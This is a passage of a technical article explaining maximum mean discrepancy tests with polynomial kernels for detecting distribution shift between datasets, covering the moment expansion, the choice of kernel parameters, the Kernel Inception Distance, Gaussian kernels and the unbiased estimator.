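# Unbiased maximum mean discrepancy with polynomial kernels as a test for distribution shift between datasets

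## Testing whether two datasets come from the same distribution

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two probability distributions. Researchers in machine learning and bioinformatics introduced it in 2006 for two-sample tests, which use a sample from each of two distributions to decide whether the distributions differ. To compute MMD, one maps the data points into a space of features, averages each dataset's points there, and takes the distance between the two averages. A function called a kernel determines the features. With a polynomial kernel, the features are products of the data's coordinates, so MMD compares means, variances, correlations and higher moments up to a chosen degree.

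A model's score on a dataset proposed as out-of-distribution reflects its robustness to new data only if that dataset really differs from the in-distribution data, which developers used to train or calibrate the model. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that earlier robustness evaluations of language models assumed a shift without measuring it. They split WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models, by time, type of user or place to make 192 pairs of datasets, and estimated the gap within each pair from 1,000 prompts per dataset. One of their measures was MAUVE, an overlap score for text collections on which lower values mean a larger gap. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions averaged 0.05. Both kinds of pair are labelled "out-of-distribution",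 but the gap was much larger between regions than between periods.

### Whole datasets and single inputs

"Out-of-distribution detection" usually refers to a different task, flagging single unusual inputs as they reach a model. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on one input, which is declared out-of-distribution if its score falls below a threshold. This is a sensible way to catch anomalies, but Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, judge it poorly suited to detecting a shift in the distribution.

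A dataset can shift even when every example in it looks ordinary. In one experiment in *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) removed some or all of the images of one class from the test sets of standard image datasets. The remaining images were ordinary, so a detector that examined them one at a time would have had nothing to flag, although the dataset as a whole had changed. Conversely, individual examples can look odd when there is no shift, since any large sample of in-distribution data contains a few oddities. Rabanser and colleagues add that with a single example from the candidate dataset, the two-sample problem reduces to anomaly detection, and that with many examples, their method cannot decide whether any given one is in- or out-of-distribution.

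A test on datasets can still use scores computed for single inputs. Dadalto and colleagues score every item in a reference window and a test window, then compare the two sets of scores.

### Hypotheses and errors

We have m points x from a distribution P and n points y from a distribution Q, all independent of one another, and we want to know whether P and Q differ. Independence is an assumption about how the data was collected, and it fails if, for example, a thousand prompts come from only ten users.

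The null hypothesis is that P = Q. A test computes a number called the test statistic from the two samples and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic exceeds a threshold. Analysts commonly find this threshold by reshuffling the pooled data. A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when P and Q are the same, and a Type II error is failing to reject it when they differ. The level of the test, α, is an upper bound on the probability of a Type I error, which the analyst sets beforehand, often at 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, or one minus the probability of a Type II error.

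*A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, a 2006 conference paper by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports a case that shows why both Type I and Type II errors matter. They compared gene-expression data from healthy and cancerous tissue, using samples of only 25 specimens with 12,600 measurements each. At level 0.05, one version of their MMD test wrongly rejected in 4.5% of comparisons between samples of the same tissue type and missed the difference in 1% of comparisons between healthy and cancerous tissue (a power of 99%). A multivariate t-test, which compares means, never rejected, so it made no Type I errors but missed every difference between healthy and cancerous tissue.

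An analyst can set the Type I error rate in advance, but cannot do the same for the Type II error rate without assuming something about how P and Q differ. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) proves this with an example in which Q picks at random from a fixed list of m² points drawn from P. If P is continuous, Q is very different from P because all its probability is on a finite list. Yet m draws from Q will hit m different entries more than 60% of the time, and m different entries are an ordinary sample from P. No test can tell P and Q apart in those cases, and a longer list brings their probability as close to 1 as desired. A failure to reject therefore never establishes that two datasets come from the same distribution.

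### From data to mean embeddings

Statisticians have long studied the two-sample problem for single numbers. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the early solutions. This test measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distribution functions. Texts and images are harder to compare, so one first turns each item into a vector, called its representation, such as a text embedding or a network's activations. For example, *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, computes MMD on image features from a pretrained vision model. Such vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so dividing the space into bins and comparing counts fails because almost every bin is empty.

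*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results on different representations of the same samples. A representation usually maps many inputs to the same vector, so the distribution of inputs can shift while the distribution of vectors stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues call such cases trivial to construct but suspect that they are very rare without an adversary.

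A two-dimensional example shows what kernels do. Let x₁ be 1 for a long prompt and −1 for a short one, and let x₂ be 1 for a formal prompt and −1 for a casual one. Under P, half the prompts are long and formal, (1, 1), and half are short and casual, (−1, −1). Under Q, half are long and casual, (1, −1), and half are short and formal, (−1, 1). Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution under P as under Q, and both means are (0, 0). P and Q differ only in how length and formality are correlated.

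Now take the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)², a polynomial kernel of degree two with scale one and offset zero. Multiplying out gives

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²,

which is the ordinary inner product of φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²) with φ(y). The function φ is the feature map, and a kernel is any function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of x and y after such a mapping. Both kinds of prompt under P land on (1, √2, 1). Both kinds under Q land on (1, −√2, 1). The mean embedding of a distribution, written μ(P) or μ(Q), is the average feature-space position of points from it, so here these two vectors are the mean embeddings. They differ by 2√2 in the middle coordinate, and the squared distance between them is 8.

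*A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* (Schrab, 2025) sets out the equivalence that lets us avoid writing out φ in practice. A symmetric function k can be written as an inner product k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ for some feature map φ exactly when the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the points xᵢ and the weights cᵢ. Each such k has a unique space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and every function f in that space satisfies f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩. In the example, the space contains the functions a·x₁² + b·√2 x₁x₂ + d·x₂², and the norm of such a function, ‖f‖, is the length of its coefficient vector (a, b, d).

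### The largest difference in means

Gretton and colleagues define MMD through functions, without mentioning distance at all. Choose a class F of functions. For each f in F, take its mean under P minus its mean under Q. MMD is the largest value this difference can reach:

MMD = sup { E f(x) − E f(y) : f in F },

where E denotes the mean, x comes from P and y from Q, and "sup" stands for the least upper bound.

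The function class F has to be rich enough to detect real differences between P and Q, but restricted enough for MMD to be estimated from finite samples. If F contained all bounded continuous functions, MMD would be zero only when P = Q, but its estimate would be useless. For any two samples with no point in common, F would contain a function that equals 1 on every point of one sample and −1 on every point of the other, so the difference in sample means would be large even if both samples came from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues instead use the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, meaning all its functions with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. The norm has to be capped because doubling f doubles the difference in means.

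With this choice the search over infinitely many functions has an exact answer. Since f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and an average of inner products with f is the inner product of f with the average,

E f(x) = ⟨f, μ(P)⟩ and E f(y) = ⟨f, μ(Q)⟩.

Subtracting, the difference in means is ⟨f, μ(P) − μ(Q)⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. As ‖f‖ is at most 1, the difference can be no larger than ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖, and it reaches that value when f points in the same direction as μ(P) − μ(Q). Hence

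MMD² = ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖².

Expanding the square gives ⟨μ(P), μ(P)⟩ + ⟨μ(Q), μ(Q)⟩ − 2⟨μ(P), μ(Q)⟩. Each of these terms is an inner product of two averages, which is the average inner product over independent pairs, and the inner product of two mapped points is just the kernel. Let x′ be a second, independent draw from P and y′ a second, independent draw from Q. Then

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

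Squared MMD is the average similarity within P plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity between them, where the kernel measures similarity. In the prompt example, any two points from P have inner product 2 or −2, so the kernel gives 4, and the same holds for Q. A point from P and a point from Q have inner product 0, so the kernel gives 0. Squared MMD is therefore 4 + 4 − 0 = 8, which matches the squared distance we found from the features.

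This derivation assumes that the mean embeddings exist and that x′ is independent of x. The embeddings exist if the mean of √k(x, x) is finite under each distribution, which for a polynomial kernel of degree p means that moments up to order p are finite. Independence fails when an estimate of the formula from a sample includes comparisons of a point with itself.

Papers also use "MMD" for both the distance and its square. Most software reports the squared value, and Rabanser and colleagues define "MMD" as the squared distance. Anyone comparing values from different papers should check whether each one is squared.

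### The witness function

The function that attains the largest difference is the witness function. Up to a scaling factor its value at a point t is

w(t) = E k(x, t) − E k(y, t),

the average similarity of t to points from P minus its average similarity to points from Q. For the prompts it works out at 4t₁t₂, positive for the long formal and short casual prompts of P and negative for the prompts of Q. Gretton and colleagues plot a less obvious case, a Gaussian against a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, using a Gaussian kernel (one that decays smoothly with distance) and 20,000 samples. The witness function dips below zero at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is the higher of the two, and rises above zero in between. On real data one can sort items by their witness values to see which kinds of item account for a gap between two datasets. The ranking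 describes the difference between the datasets; it does not classify the items, because an ordinary in-distribution item may well fall in a region where the candidate set is denser.

### Where the framework came from

In 1953, Robert Fortet and Édith Mourier compared distributions by the largest difference in means over a class of functions, long before kernels were used for this purpose. Statisticians call such measures integral probability metrics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also one, with a different choice of F.

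*Integrating Structured Biological Data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) presented the kernel version in August 2006 as a test for biological data. It was intended for data integration, where researchers want to know, before pooling measurements from two laboratories, that the laboratories' procedures have not made the measurements differ. The test relied on the statistic's behaviour in large samples. In the conference paper of the same year, Gretton and colleagues approximated that behaviour more accurately and added a test whose guarantees hold at any sample size, but which misses many real differences. The proceedings came out in print the following year, so some bibliographies list the paper as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2007).

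Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008) followed with a longer technical report, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*. They supplied proofs that the conference paper had left out, and observed that any classifier trained to separate two samples also gives a measure of how far apart they are. The report's description of the Gaussian and Laplace plot reverses the signs given by its own formula. The 2012 journal article replaced the report and is now the standard reference.

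The 2012 article also extended the theory to characteristic kernels, for which MMD is by definition zero only when the two distributions are identical. The earlier papers had proved this property for universal kernels, a demanding condition, on data in a compact space. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic on all of Euclidean space. Polynomial kernels are not characteristic, so they can miss differences between distributions. For example, the fourth-degree kernel in *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a work on simulated particle showers, gives a squared MMD of zero for any two distributions that agree in their first four moments.

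## What a polynomial kernel compares, and how to choose its degree and offset

A polynomial kernel has the form k(x, y) = (γ x·y + c)^p, where the scale γ is positive, the offset c is zero or positive, and the degree p is a whole number. In the example of long and short prompts, γ was 1, c was 0 and p was 2, and the squared MMD of 8 came entirely from the correlation between length and formality. Squared MMD under any polynomial kernel is a weighted sum of differences in moments, and γ, c and p determine the weights.

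### The expansion into moments

The binomial theorem turns the kernel into a sum of powers of x·y:

(γ x·y + c)^p = Σ C(p, j) γ^j c^(p−j) (x·y)^j, for j from 0 to p,

where C(p, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of p. Each power of x·y is itself an inner product. Squaring x·y, for instance, gives the sum of x_a x_b y_a y_b over all pairs of coordinates a and b. This is the inner product of the table of all products x_a x_b with the same table for y. In the same way, (x·y)^j is the inner product of two arrays, one holding every product of j coordinates of x and the other every product of j coordinates of y.

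The average of such an array over a distribution P is the j-th raw moment tensor of P, written M_j(P). M₁ is the mean vector, M₂ is the table of averages E x_a x_b, and M₃ holds the averages of all triple products. "Raw" means that the coordinates run from the origin and not from the mean. For independent draws x and x′ from P, the mean of (x·x′)^j is ‖M_j(P)‖², the sum of the squared entries of the tensor. For x from P and y from Q, the mean of (x·y)^j is the inner product of M_j(P) and M_j(Q). The three averages in the formula for squared MMD therefore combine, degree by degree, into

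‖M_j(P)‖² + ‖M_j(Q)‖² − 2⟨M_j(P), M_j(Q)⟩ = ‖M_j(P) − M_j(Q)‖².

Call this squared distance D_j. The term for j = 0 is a constant and cancels, which leaves

MMD² = Σ C(p, j) γ^j c^(p−j) D_j, for j from 1 to p.

For the first four degrees this gives:

| Degree | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| 1 | γD₁ |
| 2 | 2γc D₁ + γ²D₂ |
| 3 | 3γc² D₁ + 3γ²c D₂ + γ³D₃ |
| 4 | 4γc³ D₁ + 6γ²c² D₂ + 4γ³c D₃ + γ⁴D₄ |

*Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity* (2026) proves the degree-two case with γ = c = 1, where squared MMD is 2D₁ + D₂. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) derive the cubic case with γ = 1/d and c = 1, where d is the number of coordinates. The weights on D₁, D₂ and D₃ are then 3/d, 3/d² and 1/d³. They stress that the identity is exact at every scale of the data, and they confirmed it numerically on sample moments.

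The prompt example fits the formula. With c = 0 and p = 2, only the D₂ term remains. The two tables of second moments differ by 2 in both off-diagonal entries, so D₂ = 2² + 2² = 8.

Mixed products count more than pure powers because a tensor lists every ordering of the coordinates. The average of x₁x₂x₃ appears six times in M₃ and the average of x₁³ only once, so a given difference in the first contributes six times as much to D₃. Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching*, write out the feature map with these multiplicities and count C(d + j − 1, j) distinct features of degree j. For a text embedding with 1,024 coordinates, that makes 1,024 means, about 525,000 second moments and about 179 million third moments. Computing and storing the third moments would take a lot of computation and memory, whereas the kernel needs only one inner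 product of length 1,024 for each pair of points. *MMD GAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, gives this as the main advantage of kernels over matching moments directly.

Each power (x·y)^j in the expansion is itself a kernel, and Radzikowski and Modrzejewski note that the unbiased estimate splits exactly into one part per degree. Once the inner products are computed, an analyst can report these parts separately with little extra computation, to see whether a gap between two datasets comes from their means or from higher moments.

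### The offset

With c = 0, every term except the last disappears and the kernel compares only the p-th moments, which can hide very large differences. For example, two one-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and −1 have the same second raw moment, because the variance plus the squared mean is 2 for both. With p = 2, γ = 1 and c = 0, squared MMD is therefore 0, even though the means are two standard deviations apart. With c = 1, the formula adds 2D₁ = 2 × 2², so squared MMD is 8.

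With c = 0 and an even degree, the MMD between any distribution and its mirror image through the origin is zero, because an even power of x·y stays the same when x changes sign. If the degree is odd instead, the MMD is zero between any two distributions that are symmetric about the origin, because their odd moments are all zero. For example, a cubic kernel with c = 0 gives an MMD of zero between two normal distributions with mean 0, even if one has a hundred times the variance of the other.

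Any positive offset removes both problems because it makes all the weights positive, so squared MMD is zero only if every raw moment up to degree p is the same in both distributions. A negative offset makes some of the weights negative, and the function is then no longer a kernel.

The size of a positive offset sets the balance between low and high moments. Since

(γ x·y + c)^p = γ^p (x·y + c/γ)^p,

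only the ratio c/γ affects the balance, and the factor γ^p in front multiplies every value equally. With p = 3 and γ = 1, an offset of 1 gives the mean, second-moment and third-moment terms weights of 3, 3 and 1. An offset of 10 gives 300, 30 and 1, and an offset of 0.1 gives 0.03, 0.3 and 1. The common factor matters when comparing values from different papers, but it has no effect on a permutation test, since it multiplies the observed estimate and all the reshuffled ones alike.

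### The degree, and what "not characteristic" means

The degree sets the highest moment that the kernel can compare. Consider a standard normal distribution and a fair coin that gives 1 or −1. Both have mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0, so a cubic kernel gives a squared MMD of exactly 0, whatever its scale and offset. The fourth moment is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the coin. A quartic kernel with γ = c = 1 gives D₄ a weight of 1, so the squared MMD is (3 − 1)² = 4.

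A kernel of degree four still misses some differences between distributions. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same first five moments as the standard normal, so quartic and quintic kernels both give an MMD of zero. A kernel of degree six with γ = c = 1 separates them, because their sixth moments are 9 and 15. For every degree, some distribution on finitely many points matches the normal distribution's moments up to that degree.

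Blind spots of this kind are what make polynomial kernels non-characteristic. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, work through three examples of increasing strength. A constant kernel gives zero for every pair of distributions. The plain inner product x·y gives the squared distance between the means. In their third example, the kernel (1 + x·y)² gives

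2‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖² + ‖Σ(P) − Σ(Q) + μ(P)μ(P)ᵀ − μ(Q)μ(Q)ᵀ‖²,

where μ here stands for the ordinary mean vector and Σ for the covariance matrix. This is zero exactly when the means and covariances agree, which leaves the distributions free to differ in every other way. Gretton and colleagues mention kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, as one difference that a degree-two kernel misses.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove a lemma that shows why no choice of offset or scale could help. A bounded kernel fails to separate some pair of distributions exactly when points can be given positive and negative weights that sum to zero and make the weighted features cancel. A polynomial kernel has finitely many features, so such weights exist once there are enough points. For a cubic kernel on a single number, the weights 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 on the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 work, because the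 weighted sum of any polynomial up to degree three is zero. When each group is rescaled to sum to one, the negative weights give the fair coin again, and the positive weights give a variable that is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. A cubic kernel cannot distinguish these two distributions, even though they have no value in common.

*The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which scores predicted microscope images with a cubic kernel, cautions that a low MMD need not mean that the predictions cover the full experimental distribution. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares tests for simulators in physics, similarly cautions that a low MMD with its quartic kernel need not mean that moments beyond the fourth match.

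For embeddings with 1,024 coordinates, a cubic kernel gives a squared MMD of exactly zero only if the two sets agree on about 180 million moments, which is unlikely for data collected from two different sources. A more likely problem is that the datasets differ mostly in high moments, and their low moments differ too little to distinguish from sampling error.

For most comparisons of datasets, degree two already covers means, variances and correlations. Degree three adds asymmetry and degree four adds the weight of the tails. A higher degree does not always give a better test, because each added term adds sampling error to the estimate, and the highest-degree terms depend most on a few extreme points.

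### Centring, standardising and vector length

Raw moments depend on where the origin is, so the same gap between two datasets can give very different MMD values. For example, suppose p = 2 and γ = c = 1, and two normal distributions have variance 1 and means 0 and 1. The means differ by 1 and the second raw moments are 1 and 2, so squared MMD is 2 + 1 = 3. If 10 is added to every data point in both sets, the means still differ by 1, but the second raw moments become 101 and 122, and squared MMD rises to 2 + 21² = 443.

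A difference in variance does not grow in this way. Variances of 1 and 4 with equal means give D₂ = 9 wherever the origin is. When the data are far from the origin, a polynomial kernel therefore responds mainly to differences in means, and even its second-moment term mostly counts those differences again rather than measuring differences in variances and correlations. *MMD GAN* describes the degree-two kernel as "inexact" moment matching for this reason. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) addresses the problem with a different distance between moments, designed to be less sensitive to such shifts. For a polynomial kernel, the simple remedy is to centre the data first.

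Centring must subtract the same vector from both datasets, such as the mean of the in-distribution data. Subtracting each dataset's own mean would erase any difference between the means. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski point out that it would also distort a permutation test, because the observed samples would have identical means while the reshuffled ones generally would not. The safest common vector is the mean of either the pooled sample or in-distribution data that the test does not otherwise use.

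Units matter even more than the origin. Multiplying every vector by s multiplies D_j by s^(2j), so doubling the vectors multiplies the mean term by 4, the second-moment term by 16 and the third-moment term by 64. Differences in scale between coordinates also matter. If one coordinate has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, a shift of the same relative size counts 10,000 times as much in D₁, and a change of the same relative size in its third moment counts 10¹² times as much in D₃, so the kernel in effect compares only that coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, computed from the same data as the common mean, puts them on the same scale. The exception is a coordinate that hardly varies in the in-distribution data, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies its noise.

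Many text-embedding models return vectors of length one, and for these the common setting γ = 1/d is a poor choice. The inner product of two such vectors lies between −1 and 1. With d = 1,024 the quantity u = x·y/d is therefore at most about 0.001 in size. The cubic kernel expands to

(1 + u)³ = 1 + 3u + 3u² + u³,

in which 3u is at most about 0.003, 3u² at most about 0.000003 and u³ at most about one billionth. The kernel is almost exactly linear, and the test compares little more than the means. In terms of the expansion, D₂ has 1/1,024 of the weight of D₁. Setting γ = 1 for unit-length vectors restores weights of 3, 3 and 1. Multiplying every vector by √1,024 = 32 and keeping γ = 1/d has the same effect.

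The cubic term can also dominate the other two, as it does for the 128-coordinate embeddings of VGGish, an audio network. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski report that x·y/d typically has a magnitude on the order of 10,000 for these embeddings. A kernel with the same degree, offset and scaling rule is therefore nearly linear on one set of embeddings and nearly purely cubic on another.

Standardised data fall in between. If the 1,024 coordinates were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product of two unrelated vectors divided by d would typically be around 1/32, and the linear part of the kernel would still be about 32 times the quadratic part. Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, which makes inner products larger and the imbalance smaller. γ and c are best chosen after computing the typical size of γ x·y on a sample of in-distribution pairs, then kept fixed for every candidate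 set.

### Which moments must exist

Squared MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree p is well defined only when the data have finite moments up to order p, which heavy-tailed data may not have. For example, a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of such data, has a finite mean and variance but no finite third absolute moment, so squared MMD is well defined with a quadratic kernel but not with a cubic one.

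For the unbiased estimate to have finite variance, the data must meet a stronger condition than this, because the variance involves the square of the kernel. Finite moments up to order 2p are enough, so order six for a cubic kernel and order eight for a quartic one. Sriperumbudur and colleagues observe that nobody can check such conditions on an unknown distribution, and prove that the mean embedding exists for every distribution only if √k(x, x) is bounded. Polynomial kernels don't meet this condition unless the data are bounded.

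Unit-length embeddings are bounded, so all their moments are finite. Unnormalised activations usually have finite moments too, but a few very long vectors can dominate the estimate. In a cubic kernel, a vector ten times as long as the rest has degree-three features a thousand times as large. Normalising the vectors removes that risk, but the test then can't distinguish datasets that differ only in the lengths of their vectors.

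### The Kernel Inception Distance

The best-known polynomial kernel in machine learning comes from the evaluation of image generators. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. It passes both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, takes the 2,048 activations of a late layer as the representation of each image, and estimates squared MMD with the kernel

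k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³.

In the notation used here, γ is 1/d, c is 1 and p is 3. Although the name includes "distance", the value is a squared distance.

They chose this kernel to avoid correlations between the score and the generators' training objective, and because it left no kernel parameters to tune. The generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by trying to fool a second network, and many of them used MMD itself as the training objective, mostly with other kernels. The kernel is the default polynomial kernel in scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

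Their other arguments for KID compare it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the established score, which fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of activations and compares the two fits. Inception activations are not Gaussian, since they are never negative and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. KID doesn't assume a form for the distribution, and its cubic kernel compares skewness as well as means and variances. KID also has a simple unbiased estimate, which FID lacks.

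These are good reasons for a score that many laboratories will apply to many generators, but they don't show that degree three, or an offset of 1 with a scale of 1/d, is the best choice for detecting a shift between datasets. With these settings, the mean term has a weight of 3/d, the second-moment term 3/d², and the third-moment term 1/d³. Because the activations are never negative, their means lie away from the origin, so differences in means also affect the second- and third-moment terms.

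The Kernel Video Distance, introduced later in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), uses the kernel (x·y + 1)³, which omits KID's division by d. On the same vectors, this kernel gives the third-moment term d² times as much weight relative to the mean term as KID's does. Values from the two kernels are therefore not comparable, and either is hard to interpret without knowing γ, c, p and the preprocessing.

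### The case for Gaussian kernels

The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is characteristic, so it has no such blind spots. It is also bounded, so the data need not have finite moments, and it depends only on the difference x − y, so moving the origin has no effect. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generators of radiology images, uses it because it is characteristic and bounded. It applies the kernel to unit-length embeddings and averages five versions with different values of σ.

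The relation to polynomial kernels is closer than it looks. Expanding the square in the exponent gives

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) = exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖y‖²/2σ²) · exp(x·y/σ²),

and the last factor is the sum of (x·y)^j / (j! σ^(2j)) over all j. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) uses this expansion to describe the Gaussian kernel as an infinite-order version of the polynomial kernel. Its squared MMD is a weighted sum of squared differences in moments of every order, after each point has received a weight that shrinks with its distance from the origin. For unit-length vectors that weight is the same for all points. The Gaussian kernel then compares ordinary raw moments of all orders, with D_j weighted in proportion to 1/(j! σ^(2j)).

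The Gaussian kernel distinguishes the standard normal from the coin. Its bandwidth σ determines how much each order counts, as γ and c do for the polynomial kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski prove that when σ is large, the squared MMD is approximately ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖²/σ², where μ is the ordinary mean, and differences in covariance enter only with weights of order 1/σ⁴. A very wide Gaussian kernel is therefore nearly a linear one. If σ is very small, the kernel is close to zero for any two distinct points, and the estimate contains almost no information.

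The usual compromise is the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of data points. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested it on embeddings of music, audio and images. They drew two samples of 780 points from the same collection, altered one in a known way, and ran a permutation test at level 0.05, usually 20 times for each setting. One alteration shifted the mean, and another rotated the points about their mean, which preserves the mean and total variance but changes which coordinates vary together. The rotation moved the distribution at least as far as the mean shift did, measured by transport distance, which is roughly the average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

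With the median heuristic, the Gaussian kernel detected the mean shift in every run but the rotation in at most 4 of 20. On music and audio, it detected the rotation in 18 to 20 of 20 runs with a much smaller bandwidth, where σ² was 0.05 to 0.1 times the median squared distance. With σ² at 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test missed even most of the mean shifts. On images, no single Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in more than 26 of 50 runs, but an exponential kernel that sums absolute differences between coordinates detected it in all 20 runs.

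The cubic kernel of KID also detected every mean shift and almost no rotations. When every point was moved a tenth of the way towards the mean, the Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic detected the change in every run, and the cubic kernel in at most 6 of 20. The population value of KID does include the difference in covariance. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski attribute the misses to noise in the full statistic at this sample size, and caution that the weights alone do not predict power.

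So being characteristic is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it concerns the exact value of squared MMD, which a finite sample can only estimate. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that, for a broad class of characteristic kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD when they differ only in fine, rapidly oscillating detail. Takhanov (2021), in *How many moments does MMD compare?*, reaches a related conclusion by approximating general kernels. He finds that MMD in effect compares a limited number of local moments, and that this number depends on how quickly the singular values of a function derived from the kernel fall off.

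A polynomial kernel needs tuning too. Bińkowski and colleagues left γ, c and p at their defaults, but on unit-length vectors those defaults produce a nearly linear kernel. This is much the same problem as using a Gaussian kernel that is too wide. Schrab describes estimators that combine several kernels so that the result does not depend on one bandwidth. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran a test of this kind. It detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs on every type of embedding, but took about 16 times the computing time of a single kernel.

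### Low moments of a rich representation

One defense of polynomial kernels is that the differences they detect also depend on the features they are applied to. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that KID is also an MMD on the images themselves, with the kernel K(x, y) = k(φ(x), φ(y)), where φ maps an image to its Inception activations. These activations are complicated functions of the pixels, so even their means can reflect differences that no low moment of the pixels would show.

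For example, suppose we represent each number from the normal distribution and the coin by 1 if it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and by 0 otherwise. The mean of this feature is about 0.38 under the normal distribution and 0 under the coin. A linear kernel on this feature, the weakest polynomial kernel, gives a squared MMD of about 0.15, whereas a cubic kernel on the original numbers gave zero.

Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. *Beyond FVD* (2024) measures the quality of generated videos with a polynomial-kernel MMD on the features of V-JEPA, a network trained on video. It reports that this combination needs far fewer samples for a stable estimate than the usual video score, and it also compares the candidate measures by their agreement with human judgements. This supports pairing a good representation with a simple kernel, although a measure that agrees with viewers may still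 miss some shifts. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also ran their kernels on ten real comparisons, mostly between generative models and their data. The cubic kernel and the Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic detected a difference in all ten, and only the narrow Gaussian kernel missed one.

They applied rotations and contractions directly to the embeddings, and the cubic kernel missed most of these changes on Inception features too. A rich representation therefore does not make low moments sensitive to every change within it. Their experiments do not settle whether such changes arise in real data, or whether they would matter if they did. A network trained on one kind of data may also respond weakly to the distinguishing features of another, and Bińkowski and colleagues themselves replaced Inception with a digit classifier when they scored images of handwritten digits.

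A characteristic kernel also cannot recover information that the representation leaves out. If a network's features do not depend on the language of a prompt, for instance, neither a Gaussian nor a polynomial kernel will detect a change from English to French.

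## Why the unbiased estimate leaves out the diagonal terms

Squared MMD combines averages over the distributions P and Q. The obvious estimate replaces each one with an average over m points sampled from P and n points sampled from Q. This estimate is too high on average because it compares every point with itself, and with a polynomial kernel the error can be much larger than the difference between the datasets.

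### The two estimates

The biased estimate of squared MMD is

(1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. For a sample of three points, the first sum adds up nine kernel values:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | **k(x₁, x₁)** | k(x₁, x₂) | k(x₁, x₃) |
| x₂ | k(x₂, x₁) | **k(x₂, x₂)** | k(x₂, x₃) |
| x₃ | k(x₃, x₁) | k(x₃, x₂) | **k(x₃, x₃)** |

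The bold values on the diagonal are the self-comparisons. The sum is meant to estimate E k(x, x′), the average similarity of two independent draws, and a point is not independent of itself. The unbiased estimate therefore leaves out the diagonal and divides by the number of values that remain:

1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums run over i ≠ j only. The last term is the same in both estimates, because xᵢ and yⱼ are separate draws even when i = j. Statisticians call the within-sample averages U-statistics without the diagonal and V-statistics with it. Gretton and colleagues define their biased estimate as the square root of the first formula, so the two estimates in their article are on different scales.

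The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, when the kernel is chosen in advance. This guarantee no longer holds exactly if γ, c or the standardisation is set from the same points that enter the estimate. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion, avoids this problem by setting the scale of its kernel on a separate collection of real texts.

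### How large the bias is

The first sum in the biased estimate contains m self-comparisons, each with mean E k(x, x), and m(m−1) other values, each with mean E k(x, x′). Dividing by m² gives an average of

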